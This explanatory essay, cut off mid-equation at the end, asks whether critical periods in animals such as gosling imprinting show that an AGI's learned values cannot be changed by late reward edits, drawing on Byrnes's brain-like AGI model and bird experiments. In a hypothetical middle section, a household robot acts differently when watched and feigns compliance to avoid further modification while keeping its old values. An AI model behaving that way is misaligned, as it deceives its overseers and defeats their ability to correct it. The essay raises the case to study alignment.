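# Do critical periods in animals show that an AGI's values cannot be edited late?

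## Reward code, learned values and the question of late edits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI, one guess about how engineers might build it, would learn by principles like those of the human brain. People who work on this idea usually picture some form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes to get more of it. Programmers write the rule that determines the reward, but the machine learns its values from experience under that rule.

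Animals learn some of their wants too, and a few of those wants form early and then persist. A gosling that has learned to follow one moving object, which biologists call imprinting, does not easily switch to another. If a brain-like AGI had the same trait, it might keep wanting what it wanted before, even after its programmers rewrote the reward rule late in training. The question is whether the animal cases are good evidence for this. Answering it requires defining some terms, partly because everyday words like "reward", "value" and "goal" blur distinctions between things that are separate in a brain-like design.

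### Two subsystems

Much of the discussion draws on *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, began in 2022 and revised in 2026. In the third post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome wires it more or less directly. It runs inborn reactions, such as a mouse's flight from a dark shape expanding overhead, and sends training signals, including reward, to the Learning Subsystem.

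The Learning Subsystem "learns from scratch", by which Byrnes means that its outputs start out useless to the animal and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. This claim is narrower than the "blank slate". He grants in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning in each region. Only the content is missing at first, as in an artificial neural network that starts from random numbers.

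On this view, human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms but end up doing very different things because different rewards steer them. Byrnes gives the admittedly oversimplified example of a human brainstem that rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem that rewards burying nuts.

Nobody is born with the concept of debt or popularity, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent it. To explain how an inborn circuit could still react to such concepts, Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict one signal of the Steering Subsystem from whatever the animal is currently thinking. For example, one may learn which thoughts lead to a sweet taste, and another which thoughts lead to tears. One Thought Assessor predicts how good or bad things will be overall, and it serves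 as what engineers call the value function.

In a brain-like AGI, human-written code would replace the hypothalamus and brainstem. The machine would have a "reward function slot", as Byrnes calls it in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, and programmers could put anything they liked in it.

This is a contested hypothesis. Byrnes finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree with him, since few have framed the question as he does. He expects support from computational modellers such as Randall O'Reilly and opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think evolution gave the cortex specialised modules. In the comments under another of his posts, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he describes the idea that the brain does reinforcement learning at all as "definitely controversial", and attributes much of the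 disagreement to how broadly people define the term. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues as support. They found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is roughly where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put species-specific wiring. The finding is presumably consistent with other theories too.

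Separately from his claims about the brain, Byrnes expects AI developers to return to reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning as they work. The Asterisk essay notes that many AI researchers think large language models can do without this. If they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Engineers could also build an agent with a written reward function and a learned value function even if the cortex turned out to work quite differently, but then an observation about goslings would be weaker evidence about the agent.

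### The tidy robot

Suppose a household robot has a brain-like design, and its programmers want it to keep the house tidy. They write a few lines of *reward code*, also called a reward function. Each evening, this code compares a ceiling camera's image of the living room with a stored picture of the room in good order. The fewer objects are out of place, the more reward the robot gets. The code only turns an image into a number; it does not learn, and it contains no concept of a toy or a guest.

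After a year in the house the robot also has a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward a situation, a thought or a plan will bring. A bare table scores high, and so do events that tend to come before one, such as the family leaving for the day. The robot learned these scores over a year of evenings, and they need not agree exactly with the code. Perhaps it now values empty surfaces for their own sake, because they nearly always went with a good evening score. Byrnes says in *My AGI threat model* that the value function will differ from the reward function, and that saying it "might" is an understatement.

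The robot's *world-model* is what it knows about how things are and what leads to what. For example, it knows that the mugs are on the second shelf, and that the half-finished jigsaw on the carpet belongs to the daughter, who cries when it disappears. This knowledge doesn't motivate the robot by itself, because the robot can predict the tears and be indifferent to them. Its *behaviour* is what it does, such as boxing up the jigsaw on Monday.

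Reward trains the value function: when an evening turns out better or worse than the robot expected, the estimate shifts. The value function, for its part, scores plans. While the robot is still considering whether to box up the jigsaw, no reward for doing so has arrived, so it has to go by the estimate. (Byrnes does let the Steering Subsystem overrule the estimate in some circumstances, as when something hurts.)

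The family complains, and on Tuesday the programmers replace the rule so that the robot loses reward for every object it moves without a request. At that moment, only the code has changed. The robot's value function still rates clearing the pieces off the carpet highly, because it was trained for a year under the old rule. Telling the robot about the edit would not be enough to change this. The information would go into its world-model, so the robot might correctly predict that clearing the carpet tonight will lose it reward, but its value function would still score the plan highly.

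People find this odd because they expect a clever machine to do what its makers evidently meant. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the series, Byrnes answers with a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander. Aliens land and explain that they created humanity but made a mistake, because humans were supposed to eat their children. Even if the aliens could prove this, people would understand the intention and still fight to keep their children.

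The same post names two conditions that such a design can fail to meet. *Outer alignment* holds when the reward code gives high reward for what the designers intend. *Inner alignment* holds when the value function agrees with the reward code. Tuesday's edit repairs outer alignment, assuming the new code rewards the right thing where the old code rewarded the wrong one. But as soon as the programmers save the file, the value function no longer agrees with the reward code, and only further learning can make them agree again.

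### Plasticity and closure

Further learning requires a value function that can still change. Neuroscientists call this capacity *plasticity*. A brain is plastic to the extent that experience makes lasting changes to it, whether or not they are improvements. The word has the same meaning for artificial networks. In programming terms, Byrnes describes plasticity as having variables that a running program can alter.

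The textbook case of plasticity that comes and goes is ocular dominance, the degree to which neurons in the visual cortex respond to one eye more than the other. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for some weeks and then reopened it. Most neurons in an ordinary cat's primary visual cortex respond to both eyes, but in these kittens nearly all of them responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The kittens saw very poorly through the other eye, although it was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye, even for months, hardly changed the cortex. Kittens were susceptible from about the fourth week of life to about the end of the third month.

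A *sensitive period* is a stage of life in which experience shapes an animal more than it does at other stages. It is a *critical period* if the same experience has little or no effect once the stage is over. The standard example is the kittens' susceptibility to a closed eye. Many researchers use the two terms loosely, so "critical period" appears where the evidence supports only a sensitive period. *Closure* is the fall in plasticity that ends either kind of period. It is a change in the learner. A covered eye deprives the cortex of the same input at two years as at five weeks, but the cortex responds differently, for molecular reasons that researchers have partly worked out.

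In Byrnes's scheme, the genome supplies several settings, including the rate at which each brain region learns. He notes that such settings can change during development, and gives sensitive periods as an example. A programmer could write a similar schedule of learning rates into a machine, or leave it out.

Plasticity varies between parts of a brain, and the Steering Subsystem has some too. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, and one in the rat that raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated deprivation. He regards these as something like counters, with perhaps a single adjustable number each, whereas the cortex adjusts billions. A critical period in one circuit therefore does not show how plastic another circuit is. Ocular dominance concerns how a cat sees, and drawing conclusions from it about what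 a cat or a robot wants would take a further argument.

### What counts as a successful late edit

A *late reward edit* is a change to the reward code made after the agent has formed a detailed world-model and settled values. Its timing distinguishes it from the usual demonstrations of how much reward code can do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks the reader to imagine swapping the signs in the reward of AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, so that it gets +1 for losing and –1 for winning. AlphaZero would become superb at Reversi if trained under the original rule, and superb at losing at Reversi, which is a separate skill, if trained under the swapped one. A tiny change in the code produces an entirely different player, but each player learns from the beginning under its own rule. The experiment relevant to the robot would be to swap the signs after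 AlphaZero has become a champion, then see what happens to it.

Late edits can be planned. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AGI will need an inborn reward for curiosity early in training, when it knows nothing, and that programmers can probably switch the reward off later. By then the agent would have learned that seeking new information helps it achieve its other goals, so it would keep exploring. An observer who watched only its behaviour might wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

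The reverse error, thinking the edit has worked when it hasn't, is more worrying. Suppose that after Tuesday the robot leaves the jigsaw alone whenever someone is in the room, then boxes it up at three in the morning. Or suppose it leaves the jigsaw alone at all hours because it has worked out that its programmers will otherwise modify it further, and that it would then tidy less. In both cases the robot acts differently while people watch but still wants a clear carpet. The edit has succeeded only if the robot's value function has changed, so that the thought of the cleared carpet has lost its appeal and the thought of leaving other people's things where they are has gained some. Success can also be partial. A robot that no longer wants to move jigsaws but still reshelves every open book has learned some of the new rule.

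A badly written new rule can make a late edit look as if it failed. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, since the code can only respond to lies that something detects. Similarly, if the robot loses reward only for moves that the ceiling camera detects, it may come to want to leave things alone only when it is in view of the camera. The edit did change the robot's values, but the programmers had penalized the wrong thing. They could make the same mistake on the first day of training as easily as on the last, so it is no evidence that values become fixed with age.

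Telling these cases apart from outside is hard, and looking inside may not be much easier. Byrnes expects the world-model of a brain-like AGI to consist of millions of entries that no human wrote or labelled, and to keep changing as the agent runs. The reward code is short and readable, but it is also the part that people are likely to get wrong at first. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and he says that no one yet knows what to write for a powerful agent. Some mistakes may become apparent only late, once the agent is capable enough to act on them. If editing the code still changes the learned values at that stage, programmers can correct a large, mostly unreadable system by changing a small part that they understand. If it doesn't, they can learn from the code how they trained the agent, but rather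 little about what it wants now.

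## The argument from animals to machines, premise by premise

To get from a gosling that keeps following the wrong object to a machine that keeps wanting the wrong thing takes four premises.

P1. In many animals, early experience fixes preferences that later experience cannot change.

P2. The cause is general to learners, not special to brains that evolved.

P3. What closes is the learning of values, not only the learning of perception or of a target's identity.

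P4. A late reward edit is relevantly like experience that arrives after closure.

If all four premises hold, late reward edits will fail to reshape an AGI's values. No published author appears to make the whole argument, so this version is reconstructed from parts that different people have defended, mostly with language models in mind.

### What each premise claims

Biologists can test P1 by watching animals, and textbooks tend to present it as settled. JoVE's *Imprinting*, for example, describes a brief critical period after birth or hatching and a bond that is usually long-lasting. The book chapter *Imprinting and Attachment* is more cautious, describing an "apparent restriction" to early life. It also notes that chicks and ducklings prefer some objects before they have attached to anything, generally those that look most like a suitable bird. This makes any single case harder to interpret.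 A chick that ignores a red box after a week with a hen may have learned to prefer the hen, or it may have had little interest in boxes from the start.

The argument also depends on the word "cannot" in P1. If later experience can change an early preference, but only slowly or under special conditions, it follows at most that late edits to machines will be slow or will need special conditions.

P2 extends the claim from birds to software. The nearest thing to a published statement of it, at least for preferences, is Scott Alexander's *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*. He describes a distant cousin who bit into a cherry tomato as a small child, was horrified when it burst in his mouth, and still refuses tomatoes in his thirties. Alexander calls this a trapped prior, meaning an expectation so strong that it colours the experiences that might have corrected it. Trauma can do the same to adults,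 so trapped priors alone do not explain why so many of the examples come from childhood. To explain that, he uses the learning rate, the size of the adjustment a learner makes after each experience. Engineers usually start an AI training run with large adjustments and shrink them as it proceeds, because large adjustments near a good solution would overshoot it. Alexander suggests that children learn in large steps for a similar reason, and that a falling learning rate is a "general principle" which different systems implement in different ways.

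Alexander's two causes have different consequences for a machine. Engineers chose the learning rate and can raise it again. A trapped prior could survive a higher rate, because the learner would still misread the new evidence and would just update faster on the misreading. Alexander also admits that his account does not predict which events will have lasting effects. He nearly drowned at a beach as a child, but now likes beaches as much as anyone.

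P3 is easy to overlook because "preference" covers several things. A gosling is born with an urge to follow something, and imprinting determines what it follows. Suppose the tidy robot's code rewarded it for obeying the householder, and the robot learned in its first week whose voice that was. If that identification were the only thing that became fixed, programmers could still teach the robot late in life to leave jigsaws alone. They would have trouble only in getting it to obey a new householder if the house was sold.

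The separation isn't complete, though, because a reward rule can depend on something learned. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes proposes that human compassion relies on a learned detector of other people. In his hypothesis, the detector learns only when inborn cues such as faces and voices show that a person is present. Otherwise it doesn't learn, but it still responds to the thought of people, which would explain why most of us don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends. If an AGI's reward code used a detector like this, and the detector had stopped learning, a rewritten rule about how to treat people would still apply to whatever the machine had first learned to count as a person. That would limit what an edit could do, even if the value function were still fully plastic.

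The same essay shows that a critical period for values alone is at least possible to build. Separate algorithms would train the world-model and the value function, so designers could limit updates to the value function without limiting updates to the world-model, which Byrnes thinks a useful AGI must never stop updating. He would consider limiting the value function's updates because an agent that keeps learning from its reward code will eventually learn to exploit the code's mistakes, though he expects that simply stopping all desire-learning after a set time would be too crude. A machine could therefore satisfy P3 because its designers intended it to.

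P4 compares two different kinds of change. A gosling that has been following a person and then meets a goose is in a new situation with the same inborn rule, whereas programmers who rewrite the tidy robot's code on Tuesday change its rule while the house stays the same. Evolution does not rewrite the hypothalamus of a living goose, so ordinary imprinting experiments contain no late reward edit. The closer comparison would be an adult animal whose inborn rewards change.

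One version of P4 survives this. If the value function has nearly stopped learning, unusual rewards will barely change it, whether they come from a new world or a new rule. But this version needs an explanation of why the value function stopped learning. According to the Asterisk essay, the brain's Steering Subsystem controls both when the Learning Subsystem learns and what it learns from. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could presumably edit the learning schedule along with the reward code.

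### Published versions of the argument

*The Imprinting Window (AI)*, an unsigned encyclopedia entry in You On AI Field Guide, comes closest to making the whole argument. It applies the work of Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who made imprinting famous, to pretraining, the long opening stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The entry claims that a model's parameters change more freely during pretraining than they ever do again, so all later training makes only marginal changes. Its main support for this is the analogy to geese, and it gives no measurement of how far later training can change a model. It also concerns the text a model absorbs and does not discuss reward code.

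Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, compare a language model to a child. They want developers to rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single persistent "I", with values present from the beginning, because by the time developers usually add values, the window for deep alignment "may already have closed". In a footnote, they warn against leaning too heavily on such comparisons, but add that humans are the only generally intelligent organisms anyone has examples of aligning. They also complain that ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to some task, can undo its alignment by accident. If so, late training can still change a model's alignment, which fits awkwardly with a closed window. They could reply that fine-tuning only strips off a thin layer and exposes what pretraining left underneath, but no fact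 about children would establish that claim about the insides of language models.

A 2026 essay, *Models Can't Remember Their Training. Neither Can You*, compares a model's training to the early childhood years that people forget, when their first relationships formed them. It recommends forming the model's character straight after pretraining, before the usual alignment training. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is weaker in some places, because models have no bodies and no clear counterpart to the infants who waste away when adults feed them but otherwise neglect them. In July 2026 its author registered an experiment to test whether values taught in a developmental order hold up better under pressure than the same values taught without that order. Most developmental analogies don't offer a prediction that could fail in this way. However, the prediction is about the benefits of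 starting early, not about whether values can be edited late, and the author hopes for a model that can still change its mind when it hears a good argument.

### Three routes from animals to machines

Evidence from animals could apply to machines if the two share a mechanism, face the same pressure, or can be described by the same mathematics. People who find the gosling comparison persuasive rarely say which of these they have in mind, and evidence for one may not support another.

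The mechanism route rests on the premise that the parts or processes that close learning in a brain will also be present in the machine. The best-known case of this kind for reasoning about AI from human learning is *shard theory*, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. It holds that reward builds up many separate desires, or shards, each active in particular contexts. A child who has enjoyed juice acquires a shard that inclines them towards plans leading to juice, and an adult's values are a large collection of shards that are traded off against one another. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope argued that brains and deep learning have turned out to be strikingly alike, since both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with comparatively little reinforcement to direct the result. He wants AI to acquire values by the human process as far as possible, because nobody can list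 everything that matters about human values, and copying the process might reproduce the parts that people would leave off the list.

Turner argues that people are the only known general intelligences with human values, so whatever gave them those values must exist and can be studied. Some people care about diamonds, for instance, and there must be a step-by-step causal explanation of how each of them came to. He would rather look for that explanation than speculate about idealised agents. But he explicitly does not want to treat humans as a black box and extrapolate from how they turned out. On his view, one would have to explain why people, or goslings, keep their early preferences before using that observation to argue about machines.

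Pope is at least as wary. In the same interview, he said that everyday analogies mislead in deep learning, as they do in quantum mechanics, and he included analogies to human learning in the warning. He also remarked that the brain's reward circuitry supervises thinking throughout life, and that a version which switched on only after childhood would be absurd for an organism. Lifelong reward fits better with values that keep changing than with values that become fixed, though it does not prove lifelong plasticity. So shard theory offers a reason to take human evidence seriously, but no particular reason to believe P3.

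A finding that the learning process itself closes critical periods would support the mechanism route. If neuroscientists removed every known molecular brake on plasticity in an adult animal and its early preferences stayed just as firm, the cause would probably be something that a brain-like machine would share. If removing the brakes restored learning, that would weaken the route, because closure would then depend on dedicated parts that a machine would have only if an engineer put them in.

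Human evidence is also hard to interpret because people's conduct may be steadier than their values. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that constrain people. *Alignment is social* (2025) likewise explains how people come to act well towards others more by their societies than by their individual preferences. An adult who has behaved decently since childhood has usually spent that time among people who expected it. Relatedly, in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes the idea that safety requires only raising an AGI in a loving human family as tempting but mistaken.

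The pressure route doesn't require animals and machines to share any parts. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately because flight was useful to all of them. Evolution and engineers may likewise both arrive at closure because it solves a problem that any learner has. This route would gain support if unrelated animals had evolved closure wherever they met some condition that AI developers also meet, and if developers who met it tended to choose the same solution. Shrinking learning rates are a modest example of developers doing so. The route loses support if closure depends on circumstances peculiar to animals, such as having one mother and needing to find her immediately. Sheep provide some evidence of such dependence. According to JoVE, ewes learn the scent of their own lambs within a few hours of giving birth, so the window opens in adulthood, when there is something to learn.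 An engineer who imitated this would open a learning window whenever the reward code changed.

Developers also have aims and powers that evolution lacked. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. It replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evolution selected humans purely for reproduction, yet humans use condoms. Breeders can select for any trait they want, including a willingness to be retrained. Alexander makes a similar distinction in *What Can Fetish Research Tell Us* (2023), which otherwise uses misdirected human desires as a source of ideas about AI. He says that evolution controls the genes but not the experiences that reinforce behaviour, whereas the people who train an AI can control those experiences directly.

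On the mathematics route, critical periods would close because of how any system learns when it adjusts many parameters to fit its experience, whatever it is made of and whoever built it. Lee, Wood and Wood, in *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning and a built-in reward for curiosity to study which learning mechanisms generate imprinting. The argument needs an artificial agent to form an early attachment and then keep that preference after the reward is changed and the learning rate is left alone. If the preference changes to match the new reward, that would be evidence against the mathematics route, at least for agents of that kind.

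Byrnes expects the value function to follow the reward code. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that learning keeps improving the match between them unless something interferes: the designers limit the updates, the agent avoids experiences that would change its value function, or a prior becomes trapped. This is a theoretical argument about a machine that nobody has built, but Byrnes has done the most to describe such a machine. On his account, old values persist only if something stops learning from changing them, whereas under P2 they persist by default.

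### How much a gosling counts

The bare observation that some animals close is weak evidence for P2, even if it is entirely correct. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose closure is either universal to learners or a local adaptation that evolution gave to certain animals. If it is universal, the probability of seeing it in a species we examine is 0.9, allowing for the odd botched experiment. If it is a local adaptation the probability is still 0.6, because animals often have good reasons to settle early on a mother or a mate, and because biologists study imprinting in species where it is conspicuous. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

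0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that closure is universal (odds of 1 to 4) should raise that to about 27% (odds of 1.5 to 4).

Each new bird should raise the odds by less than another factor of 1.5. Geese and ducks are close relatives that face similar problems, so once goslings have shown closure, ducklings will probably show it too on either hypothesis, and the second ratio is close to 1. An exception counts for more. On the same invented numbers, the probability that a species lacks closure is 0.1 if closure is universal and 0.4 if it is local, so finding one such species divides the odds by four. It would take four independent confirmations to outweigh that.

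A learner with no evolutionary history would be much more informative. Suppose researchers find that an artificial network's early values resist later reward, although nobody programmed its plasticity to fall. If closure is universal, the probability of this result might again be 0.9. If closure is an adaptation of certain animals, there is little reason to expect it in a network, and 0.1 seems generous. The result would then multiply the odds that closure is universal by nine, which is six times the factor for the gosling and a fair reason to run the experiment on the network. The factor of nine is as invented as the earlier numbers, however, and even certainty about P2 would leave P3 and P4 to argue for.

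## What imprinting fixes, and how firmly

Young birds are the strongest case for P1, the premise that early experience fixes preferences that later experience cannot change. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz noted that newly hatched greylag goslings would follow a human keeper, whereas curlew chicks would not. He concluded that curlews hatch with some knowledge of what their proper companion looks like, while greylag geese have to learn it. He and his successors claimed that this learning needs no reward such as food or warmth, can happen only in a short period early in life, and is irreversible. Lorenz also thought it determined whom the bird would court as an adult.

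P1 depends on imprinting being irreversible and confined to a short period. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) reviews decades of experiments on both claims. By then, neither had held up in the form Lorenz gave it.

### Why the window ends

In the usual laboratory procedure, chicks or ducklings hatch in the dark. When they are about a day old, the experimenter shows them a conspicuous object for an hour or two, puts them back in the dark, and later lets them choose between that object and a new one. Many objects can take the mother's place, and a rotating red box is a standard choice. A bird that has imprinted approaches the familiar object, twitters softly beside it and calls shrilly when it disappears.

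Eckhard Hess reported in 1959 that ducklings responded most readily to such an object about 15 hours after hatching, and that by 30 hours hardly any responded. He found much the same in chicks. But in 1970 Smith and Nott used an object that also made sounds, and got chicks to start following it as late as ten days after hatching. The chicks were still following it at four weeks.

The window ends partly because the bird has already imprinted. Once it is attached to one object, it fears and avoids others, so it never gets the exposure that might attach it to them. Hoffman and colleagues showed that forced exposure to a new object can overcome this fear, after which the bird imprints on that object too. Moltz and Stettner lengthened the window by raising ducklings in diffuse, unpatterned light, presumably because the ducklings had little to become attached to.

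Much of this closure, then, need not be a fall in plasticity. The bird can still learn but stays away from what would teach it, which makes its condition more like a trapped prior than like the fixed ocular dominance of an adult cat. Gabriel Horn, who studied the brain changes behind imprinting, saw no evidence that older chicks lose the ability to form a representation of a new object. He suggested that the window may instead concern the link between that representation and the system that controls approach. (Hormones can reopen the window as well.)

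The window is hard to measure accurately because the experimenter needs older birds that have not imprinted on anything. Chicks learn features of the pen they grow up in and later approach things that resemble it.

### Reversing a first attachment

Jaynes pointed out in 1956 that "irreversible" can mean two things. The strong sense is that a bird attached to one object will never direct its social behaviour at another. The weak sense is that it may do so but will not forget the first.

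Salzen and Meyer refuted the claim that imprinting is irreversible. They hung a coloured ball in each chick's home cage for three days, and the chicks came to prefer it to a ball of another colour. Then they swapped the balls, and after three more days the chicks preferred the new one. In Kent's experiment with live hens, chicks that spent three days with one hen and then three with another preferred the second. Four hours away from a hen was enough for a chick to lose its preference for her, so the bond was not especially firm.

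The weak claim has held up better. When Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment with the balls and then isolated the chicks for three days, the new preference did not last. Bolhuis and Patrick Bateson gave chicks three days with one object, three with a second, and three with both together. When the objects differed only in colour, the chicks' preference shifted back towards the first object, but they ended with no clear preference. When the objects also differed in shape and pattern, the preference for the first one returned.

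Bateson proposes that a bird has a large memory for recognising things and a limited-capacity system that controls what it does. A familiar object takes up part of the control system and keeps other objects from connecting to it. If the bird stops seeing the object, the connection weakens and a new object can connect, but the old connection can recover. If a late edit to an AGI's reward worked this way, it might pass every test the programmers ran at the time, but the earlier values could still return when conditions changed.

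Some first attachments are harder to change. Hindman kept chicks with either another chick or a guinea pig for three weeks, then gave them the other companion. This weakened the first preference without reversing it, perhaps because three weeks is a long time for a chick. The kind of object also matters. Boakes and Panter exposed chicks for two days to either a live hen or a toy windmill, then for three days to a moving cup. The chicks that started with the windmill became attached to the cup, but those that started with the hen did not. Similarly, Bolhuis and Trooster found that chicks that began with a red box changed their preference after a day with a stuffed junglefowl, whereas chicks that began with the junglefowl kept theirs.

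Bolhuis attributes this to an inborn bias. Chicks that have seen neither object come to prefer the stuffed fowl to the box by about 50 hours after hatching, provided they have had some general stimulation, such as time in a running wheel, between roughly 20 and 40 hours. The bias is towards things with a head and neck, and a stuffed polecat triggers it as well as a hen does. The bias and the learned preference also seem to be separate in the brain, since damage to one forebrain region stops chicks from acquiring a preference for a particular object but leaves the bias intact.

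A chick that stays loyal to a hen therefore has both an inborn and a learned reason to do so, and its loyalty is weak evidence that the chick can no longer learn a new preference. Comparisons between two boxes or two hens are fairer, because the inborn bias favours neither. In those comparisons, a few days of new experience reversed the preference.

### Courtship in zebra finches

Lorenz's idea that a bird's first attachment also determines its choice of mate has not held up well. Vidal gave male chicks an artificial object for 15 days, starting on day 1, day 16 or day 31, and tested their sexual preferences at five months. The two earlier groups became attached to the object as chicks but did not prefer it to a new object as adults. The group that started on day 31 did not form that kind of attachment, but as adults they courted the object in preference to a new one. Sexual imprinting seems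 to be a partly separate process with a later and longer window.

It may also depend more on reward. Klaus Immelmann studied zebra finches raised by one zebra finch and one Bengalese finch. The sons preferred to court zebra finches, which suggested an inborn bias towards their own species. But ten Cate watched such families for the first 55 days and found that the zebra finch parent interacted more with the young. When he reduced that parent's contact with them, for example by putting it behind wire mesh, the sons' later preference shifted towards Bengalese finches.

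Kruijt and Meeuwissen tested how firmly such a preference holds. They left young male zebra finches with Bengalese foster parents for 40 days and then isolated them. At 100 days old, males with this history sang mostly to Bengalese females. Other males raised the same way skipped the tests and spent three months with a zebra finch female they could breed with, and their preference reversed. Another group could court females during a series of preference tests between 100 and 120 days, before getting a zebra finch mate. These males also shifted towards zebra finches, but they still preferred Bengalese females at the end. Immelmann and colleagues obtained similar results in 1991.

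A preference that formed in the first 40 days was still reversible after 100, and a few weeks of acting on it made it harder to reverse. Bolhuis interprets this as courtship consolidating what the bird had learned earlier. If anything similar applied to machines, the difficulty of reversing a preference would depend less on how long ago the agent acquired it than on how much the agent had acted on it. This is a large extrapolation from finches, but it could be tested.

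### Byrnes's MOMMY circuit

Byrnes sketches a mechanism for imprinting in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his series. He proposes that a Thought Assessor called MOMMY learns what the mother looks like. An inborn image processor, the optic tectum, detects mother-like objects using rules so crude that boots and boxes can also trigger it. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, whenever the detector fires, it trains MOMMY to give a high score to whatever the gosling is looking at. After that, the Steering Subsystem sends MOMMY an error signal of zero for the rest of the bird's life, so MOMMY stops changing. Its score still contributes to the reward function, which rewards the gosling for being near the object, looking at it and planning to get near it.

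```
score  = MOMMY(current_thought)
window = 13 <= hours_since_hatching <= 16
error  = (1 - score) if window and crude_detector(view) else 0
MOMMY.update(error)
reward = other_rewards + k * score
```

Here *k* is the strength of the inborn drive to stay close. The code is simplified. A working version would presumably also need examples of things that are not the mother, or MOMMY might learn to give everything a high score.

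Byrnes offers the circuit as practice in thinking about such algorithms. He considers it plausible, but says he has not read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct. Parts of it agree with the chick experiments. The chick's bias towards heads and necks is about as undiscriminating as his detector, and the brain damage results support separating an inborn bias from a learned store. But that bias appears at around two days, which is too late to train anything at 13 to 16 hours. A bigger problem is that the circuit's learning rate drops permanently to zero. If this happened in chicks, Salzen and Meyer's birds could not have switched to the second ball. A more realistic circuit would have a learning rate that falls without reaching zero, or one that depends on what the bird has already learned, and it would keep a record of the first object while learning the second.

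Even with the permanent zero, only MOMMY stops learning. The last line still produces reward, and the value function still learns from it. If the mother starts sleeping behind the barn, the gosling can learn to like the back of the barn. An experimenter who could edit the last line could set *k* to zero or make it negative, so that staying close brought no reward or negative reward. The gosling would need time to learn the difference, but nothing in the circuit would prevent it. To give the gosling a different mother, the experimenter would have to retrain or replace MOMMY instead.

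### Representation, object and worth

According to P3, the window that closes is the one for learning values. In animals, a closed window can fix at least three different things, and a late reward edit would be more likely to work for some than for others.

| What becomes fixed | Example | What a late reward edit could still change |
|---|---|---|
| A representation: how the animal perceives something | A cat's visual cortex responds to only one eye | What the cat wants among the things it can see |
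| The object of a drive: what an inborn urge is directed at | A gosling follows a boot | Whether the gosling wants to be near the boot, and how much |
| Worth: how good or bad the animal has learned that things are | An adult keeps wanting something after its inborn rewards have stopped supporting it, however much it experiences the change | Very little, for as long as the closure lasts |

Imprinting belongs in the middle row, since a chick will approach a conspicuous object before it has learned anything about mothers. In Vidal's cockerels, an object could serve as a mother without becoming a preferred mate, which suggests that each drive gets its target separately.

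Bateson's work on Japanese quail shows how much a learned preference can depend on an inborn rule. Quail that grow up with their siblings later prefer first cousins both to siblings and to birds that are less closely related or unrelated. They have learned what their family looks like, and the rule they apply to this knowledge is roughly "similar but not too similar". Changing that rule could change which birds the quail prefer without changing their memory of their siblings.

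One could object that the distinction is too neat, because a gosling attached to a boot wants to be near that boot, and wanting a particular thing is surely a value. Bateson and Reese found that the sight of an imprinting object can work as a reward in training. But this means the fixed element is in the reward rule. The genome supplies a rule with a blank in it, such as "stay close to ___", and imprinting fills in the blank. Tests of whom a chick follows don't show whether the things an animal later learns to value under the completed rule also become fixed. Sexual imprinting is more relevant to that question, because the way the parents treat the young affects it, but the urge to court is inborn there too.

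A machine could have the same weakness, as with a tidying robot that learned in its first week whose voice to obey. But its programmers would have built in that weakness themselves, and they could look for it in the code. Imprinting gives them a reason to check for anything the design leaves early experience to fill in, and much less reason to expect that the value function will become impossible to edit.

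### How much adults' attitudes change

The most extensive evidence on learned worth comes from people. In panel studies, the same people answer the same questions over several years, which shows whether their attitudes change and whether the changes last. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed 183 items about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The same people answered each item three times over a four-year period between 2006 and 2014.

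They compared two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer. In the *active updating* account, each answer starts from the previous one, and any change carries forward. In the *settled dispositions* account, each person has a fixed baseline, and their answers scatter around it because of passing moods, recent events or misread questions. The two accounts disagree about which earlier answer is the better guide to the third. If people update, it is the second answer. If they have settled, the first is equally informative. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted

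E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

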